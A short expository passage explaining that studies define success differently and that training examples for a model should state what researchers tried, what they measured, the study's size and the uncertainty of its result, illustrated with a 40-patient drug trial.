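Studies also define success differently. A yield of 5% would count as a failure in that study but as a success in the one by Toniato and colleagues. A training example should therefore state what the researchers tried, what they measured, the size of the study and the uncertainty of the result. If a trial with 40 patients did not establish whether a drug helps, the example should include that limit so that a model can repeat it accurately. Writing "the drug does not work" would teach the model a conclusion that the trial did not support.
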